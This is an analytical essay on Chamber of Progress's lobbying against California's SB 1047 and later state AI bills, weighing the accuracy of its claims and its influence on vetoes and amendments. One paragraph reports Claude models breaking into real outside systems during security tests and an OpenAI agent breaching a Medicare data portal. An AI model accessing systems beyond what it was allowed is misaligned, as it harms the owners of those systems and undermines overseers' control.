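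In September, Brookings criticized the group by name over a sentence by Jess Miers, then the group's legal counsel. She had written that the requirements "expose new model developers to severe penalties and enforcement actions" while demanding a large investment up front. Brookings listed this among misunderstandings of how deliberately the bill targeted only the best-funded developers. The sentence is defensible if read literally, because Google would be a "new model developer" whenever it trained a new model. But the group had put it under the heading about startups, where the phrase more naturally means developers that are new, as Brookings took it.

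Miers, who had left for a university post, defended the claim in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. She admitted that the bill might seem to exclude startups "for now," but argued that better hardware would bring smaller developers under it within five to ten years. This was a good objection to the February text, but not to the final one, which covered a new model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. Cheaper hardware would have moved models below that threshold. She also called BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, a covered model, although by her own figures even the much larger GPT-3 had used only about a thousandth of the computing needed to qualify.

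Her argument about derivative models was better. A company that stays responsible for what others do with its model may stop letting them modify it, and startups depend on that access. Brookings accepted part of this argument, calling it a real problem that the May text let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. It also said the final bill would make open release harder if a jury found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. So the bill could have hurt startups indirectly, by making the big developers more cautious. But the group's claim that the bill directly imposed "onerous regulations" on startups was wrong for nearly all of them.

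### Progressive language in the March letter

The group described itself in the March letter as a tech industry association that wanted "a more inclusive country." It praised AI that could translate government materials and let students talk with historical figures in languages other than English, "to better serve California's richly diverse communities." It argued that competition between models would spread the benefits of AI equitably.

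SB 1047 did not restrict translation or history lessons, which Chamber of Progress's letter used as examples. They support the group's case only if the bill would have stopped companies from developing new models, and that claim was the weakest part of the letter. But the examples let the group present its opposition to a safety bill as a defense of immigrants and schoolchildren to a Democratic-controlled legislature.

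The group also called the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, "commendable." It risked little by praising the plan, since it opposed the bill anyway, but its position was consistent. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the August letter published by the R Street Institute, complained that legislators had cut CalCompute down to a feasibility study.

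The letter left out the part of the bill that did most to protect small firms from large ones. The February text required cloud providers and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices, and banned unlawful discrimination in pricing. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, said this was necessary because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models. A group mainly worried about startups, and not about funders like Amazon and Google, would probably have mentioned the pricing rules, either to oppose them as badly designed or to praise them as the letter praised CalCompute.

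Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Their opposition makes the group's prediction that the bill would entrench incumbents less believable, because Google stood to gain if that were true. The companies may, however, have expected the costs to outweigh any advantage over smaller rivals.

### "Theoretical" harms

Chamber of Progress's March letter dismissed "machines run amok" and "computer models spun out of control" as nightmares with "no basis in reality." The Senate Judiciary Committee disputed this, naming the group and writing that its assertions stood "in direct contrast" to what industry leaders and leading academics were saying. The committee pointed to a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, signed by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, among others. Amazon and Google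 had also promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks. The group was therefore denying risks that two of its main funders publicly took seriously. That could be a sign of independence, but it was convenient for Google, which could acknowledge the risks while a group it funded told legislators they were imaginary.

By August the coalition was wording its claims more carefully. It called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such event, and Wiener, its author, agreed that existing models lacked the dangerous capabilities. *California Blinks* quotes him telling KQED that the risk was "not science fiction at all." The coalition also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because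 they cannot learn new skills independently, but this has little bearing on whether a person could use one to help build a weapon.

Chamber of Progress probably wrote at least part of the coalition letter. Its passage on California's "engineering talent, world-class universities, and entrepreneurial zeal" appears almost word for word in the March letter. The group repeated the phrase "theoretical threats" in its press release, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

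The March version of the claim has held up much worse than the August one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. In a 2026 letter released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, he and legislators from other states called recent behavior by AI models "a warning shot to us all." None of these intrusions caused mass casualties, so they don't refute what the coalition wrote in August. But they make it hard to argue that fears of models out of control had no basis in reality.

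### What AI safety supporters objected to

AI safety supporters seem to have paid little attention to Chamber of Progress. Their main target was Andreessen Horowitz. An Astral Codex Ten post called the firm's campaign "especially public-facing, confrontational, and dishonest," and mentioned "AI trade groups" among the bill's opponents without naming them. In *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who supported the bill, wrote that industry insiders were often "arguing against versions of the bill that don't exist." That description fits Chamber of Progress's campaign page well, but Lovely was writing about the industry in general. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, addressed the corrections in *Setting the Record Straight* to House Democrats who opposed the bill.

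The criticism that named Chamber of Progress came from the Senate committee's staff and Brookings, and both disputed the accuracy of its claims. Neither objected to it calling itself progressive or center-left.

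## How far its arguments shaped AI laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a month after Chamber of Progress and seven other groups asked him to. The timing is weak evidence that they persuaded him, because a group that opposes many bills will see some of them fail even if its lobbying has no effect. The evidence would be stronger if Newsom had given the group's argument as a reason, though other lobbies may have made the same argument to him. It would be stronger still if Newsom or a reporter who covered the decision had credited the group. The best evidence would show that the decision would have gone the other way without the group, and none has come to light for any of the bills discussed here.

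### The coalition letter and the veto message

Newsom and the coalition agreed most about regulating how people use AI. In the letter that the R Street Institute published, the coalition mainly objected that SB 1047 regulated the development of models "instead of misuse." In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Like the coalition, he wanted penalties for "bad actors." He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, the kind of bill the coalition had recommended.

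But the coalition wanted to punish people who misuse AI, while Newsom was describing rules that depend on where companies deploy it. Four months earlier, Chamber of Progress had opposed a Colorado law similar to what Newsom described. That law, SB 24-205, put duties on companies whose AI systems help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

Newsom rejected the coalition's claim that the harms were "entirely theoretical." He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve." He thought developers had to adopt safety protocols, and that California might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing. His own complaint, that any law should rest on "empirical evidence and science," was much milder than the coalition's. He did not address its other arguments, including that the definition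 of a covered model was vague and that Europe had set a bad example.

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. Chamber of Progress had argued nearly the opposite, that the bill was too hard on small developers. Other trade groups were much closer to Newsom's view. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA complained that a later bill, SB 53, was too lenient on small developers of risky models, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Their letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If Newsom got this argument from a trade group, it was probably one of those three.

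A group outside the coalition also made the argument about use. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a local business group, criticized the bill for regulating the technology "rather than its high-risk applications." It made this criticism the day after the veto and may have been following Newsom.

The veto message may not contain Newsom's real reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, did not believe Newsom vetoed it for covering too little, because a broader bill would have met more opposition. He recalled that Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about a "chilling effect" on small developers. That worry is closer to Chamber of Progress's case than anything in the message about small models. If Mowshowitz is right, comparing the letter with the message would show little about who persuaded Newsom.

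### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom heard from many people with more influence than Chamber of Progress. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion article in an AI news publication, blamed Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against the bill and hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. It also blamed Google and Ron Conway, a Democratic donor close to Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. Conway had stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. The article is better evidence of who had access to Newsom than of what changed his mind. It does not mention Chamber of Progress.

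News reports gave the group little or no credit either. KQED described the veto as a win for technology companies that had lobbied alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* named Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi as leading opponents. It mentioned Chamber of Progress only for releasing an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down."

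Before the veto, Newsom told the newspaper that his view of such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was." If he meant it, people who could get him on the phone, such as Conway, Kinney and Pelosi, would have had more influence than a letter from eight organizations.

Eight members of California's congressional delegation had also written to Newsom on August 15, saying it was unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with their products. Chamber of Progress had made a similar argument to the state Senate in March, so it could have influenced them. But Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had also attacked the bill well before August, and Y Combinator had made much the same point about misuse. By the time of the coalition letter, Chamber of Progress and its allies were quoting the members of Congress to support their own case.

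Opposition to the bill from Democrats in Congress also made Chamber of Progress less necessary. The coalition wrote in its letter that its members came "from across the ideological spectrum," and Chamber of Progress, a center-left lobby, helped make that true because several of the other signers were free-market groups. But Newsom already knew that prominent Democrats opposed the bill. Pelosi had come out against it, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles technology, personally lobbied lawmakers, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

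The large companies also lobbied directly. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Chamber of Progress reported spending about a quarter of that in the first half of 2025, the nearest comparable figure. Some of Google's influence may have reached Newsom through the group it funds, but Google hardly depended on the group. Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if Chamber of Progress had never written to him.

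### Changes to SB 1047 before the veto

The group may have had more effect on the text of the bill than on the veto. Brookings suggested that opponents' claims had changed the bill before it reached Newsom. Several amendments, including the cost threshold, the looser safety standard and the removal of the perjury clause, addressed complaints that Chamber of Progress had made.

The perjury amendment is the most troubling of these, because legislators removed the clause even though its critics had misdescribed it. An inaccurate argument can be as effective as an accurate one, because a sponsor with limited time may find it easier to drop a clause than to keep explaining it.

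It is hard to give Chamber of Progress much credit or blame for this. Wiener had aimed his rebuttal of the perjury claim at other opponents. The amendments also didn't win the group over. The coalition acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted several of them "in good faith," but asked for a veto because the bill still regulated developers.

### Its record on other bills

| Bill | What Chamber of Progress wanted | Outcome | Best evidence of its influence |
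|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Veto | Vetoed, September 2024 | Newsom shared part of one argument |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Veto, then a delay | Signed in 2024, later delayed | It got the delay it asked for |
| California SB 53 | Defeat | Narrowed, then signed in 2025 | None beyond being one of many opponents |
| New York RAISE Act | Veto | Amended and signed, December 2025 | None beyond being one of many opponents |
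| California AB 1064 | Defeat | Vetoed, October 2025 | A reporter named it among the lobbies Newsom echoed |
| California SB 243 | Passage, once amended | Signed, October 2025 | It backed the bill as the alternative to AB 1064 |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Changes to the rules on minors | Passed the state Senate by March 2026 | None |

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote their recommendations into SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

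The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns." They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million a year to $500 million. The changes were a substantial victory for the industry, but there is little sign that Chamber of Progress secured them. The committee listed the group as opposed outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee quoted those three at length but did not quote Chamber of Progress.

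The difference in tactics may explain this, since legislators have little reason to bargain with a group that won't accept any version of a bill. Outright opponents can still help the moderates by making them look reasonable, but nothing in the committee's account suggests they did. The committee also warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

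SB 53 was also a defeat for the group on principle. Chamber of Progress had argued that California should punish misuse and leave model development alone. A year after the veto of SB 1047, the state was regulating model development, though much more lightly than that bill would have done. SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047.

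New York followed with the RAISE Act, which also requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report incidents. In May 2025 Chamber of Progress signed a letter, published by the R Street Institute (2025), asking legislators to target "specific misuse of AI" instead. The bill passed both houses, and the group asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. It told her there was no "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today," according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

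Hochul signed the bill that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. If lobbying produced those changes, it was more likely done by the American Innovators Network, a coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, than by Chamber of Progress. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. Hochul also had California's new law as a model. Julie Samuels, one of Chamber of Progress's first directors, reacted quite differently from the group. In *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, issued by the New York industry group she runs, she thanked Hochul for her leadership.

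A federal law overriding state AI laws would have made these defeats much less important, but Congress has not passed one. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that six months later they were increasingly doing so.

On May 10, 2024, Chamber of Progress wrote to Colorado Governor Jared Polis, asking him to veto SB 24-205. The group argued that the bill's disclosure rules would expose business secrets and that the state should strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead (Chamber of Progress, 2024). It cited Google's "Responsible AI Practices" as evidence that technology companies oppose discrimination, without mentioning that Google was one of its funders. Polis signed the bill, but the group later got part of what it wanted.

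The group then asked the state's AI task force to recommend, "at a minimum," a delay, along with amendments that would set separate rules for each sector. Chamber of Progress dated these comments December 17, 2025, but the state had them on file in January 2025, so the group probably wrote them in 2024. Legislators later delayed the law, but that is weak evidence that the group's request mattered. Almost any business facing a new law would ask for a delay, and the group's comments noted that Colorado startups were complaining too.

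Levy described a wider retreat from state laws that would hold developers responsible for biased AI, and attributed it to governors who thought such bills were too onerous. Chamber of Progress made a similar argument when it wrote to Polis, but he signed the bill it was writing about.

### Chatbots for children

The best evidence that Chamber of Progress influenced an AI law concerns AB 1064, a 2025 California bill. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations.

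In an op-ed for the Times of San Diego, Kovacevich argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot was so broad that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit," and that it could discourage companies from making educational tools. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that the op-ed circulated in the legislature in the weeks before the final votes. The American Innovators Network made the same argument in its advertisements. Chamber of Progress registered nearly $200,000 in state lobbying in the first half of that year, about as much as TechNet and over three times as much as CCIA, though all three were also working on many other bills.

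Kovacevich was exaggerating if he meant the final text. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) covered only chatbots that simulated a lasting humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal conversation. It exempted tools made only for customer service, research or technical help. But legislators had narrowed the definition late in the session, so he may have been describing an earlier version. He was also partly right about general-purpose chatbots, because the bill covered those that behaved like companions.

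The legislature passed the bill by large majorities despite the op-ed. Blanca Rubio, an Assembly member who once sat on Chamber of Progress's advisory board, voted for it both times it came to the Assembly floor. Her seat on the board evidently didn't guarantee the group her vote, though one legislator's support for a popular bill is weak evidence.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using the technology. In *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that this echoed criticisms from TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress. Chamber of Progress shared that credit with the other two lobbies, but it was still much more than the group got for SB 1047. Newsom's wording was closer to that of a CCIA-led coalition, which had told legislators that the bill "effectively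 BANS" under-18s from general-purpose AI. CCIA (2025) also sent Newsom a joint letter asking for a veto, but Chamber of Progress did not sign it.

Chamber of Progress was closer to Newsom in what it supported. It and CCIA had come to support SB 243, a milder bill that requires chatbot companies to tell users when they might mistake a chatbot for a person, and to have a protocol for suicidal users. TechNet and the American Innovators Network still opposed both bills. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter bill, as CCIA and Chamber of Progress wanted, and cited SB 243 in his veto message as a reason the stricter bill wasn't needed. It probably helped that these groups had backed a bill he could sign. However, Newsom's office had been consulting on the late amendments to SB 243, so the groups may have been following his lead.

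Several child safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 because of those amendments. Tech Oversight Project complained that legislators had removed outside audits and exempted video games and smart speakers. But some of the industry's gains lasted only a year. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires outside child safety audits, crisis protocols and parental controls for companion chatbots (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

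Similar bills appeared in other states in 2026, and the group publicly disagreed with Google on one of them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that Google supported Hawaii's SB 3001, which applied extra rules when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Safety advocates thought this let companies ignore users who were obviously children. Chamber of Progress, which by then also had OpenAI as a member, objected that the wording could force companies to check ages or collect more user data. The disagreement was fairly small, since Google was also suggesting changes to the bill and a weaker duty to identify children would hardly have hurt the company.
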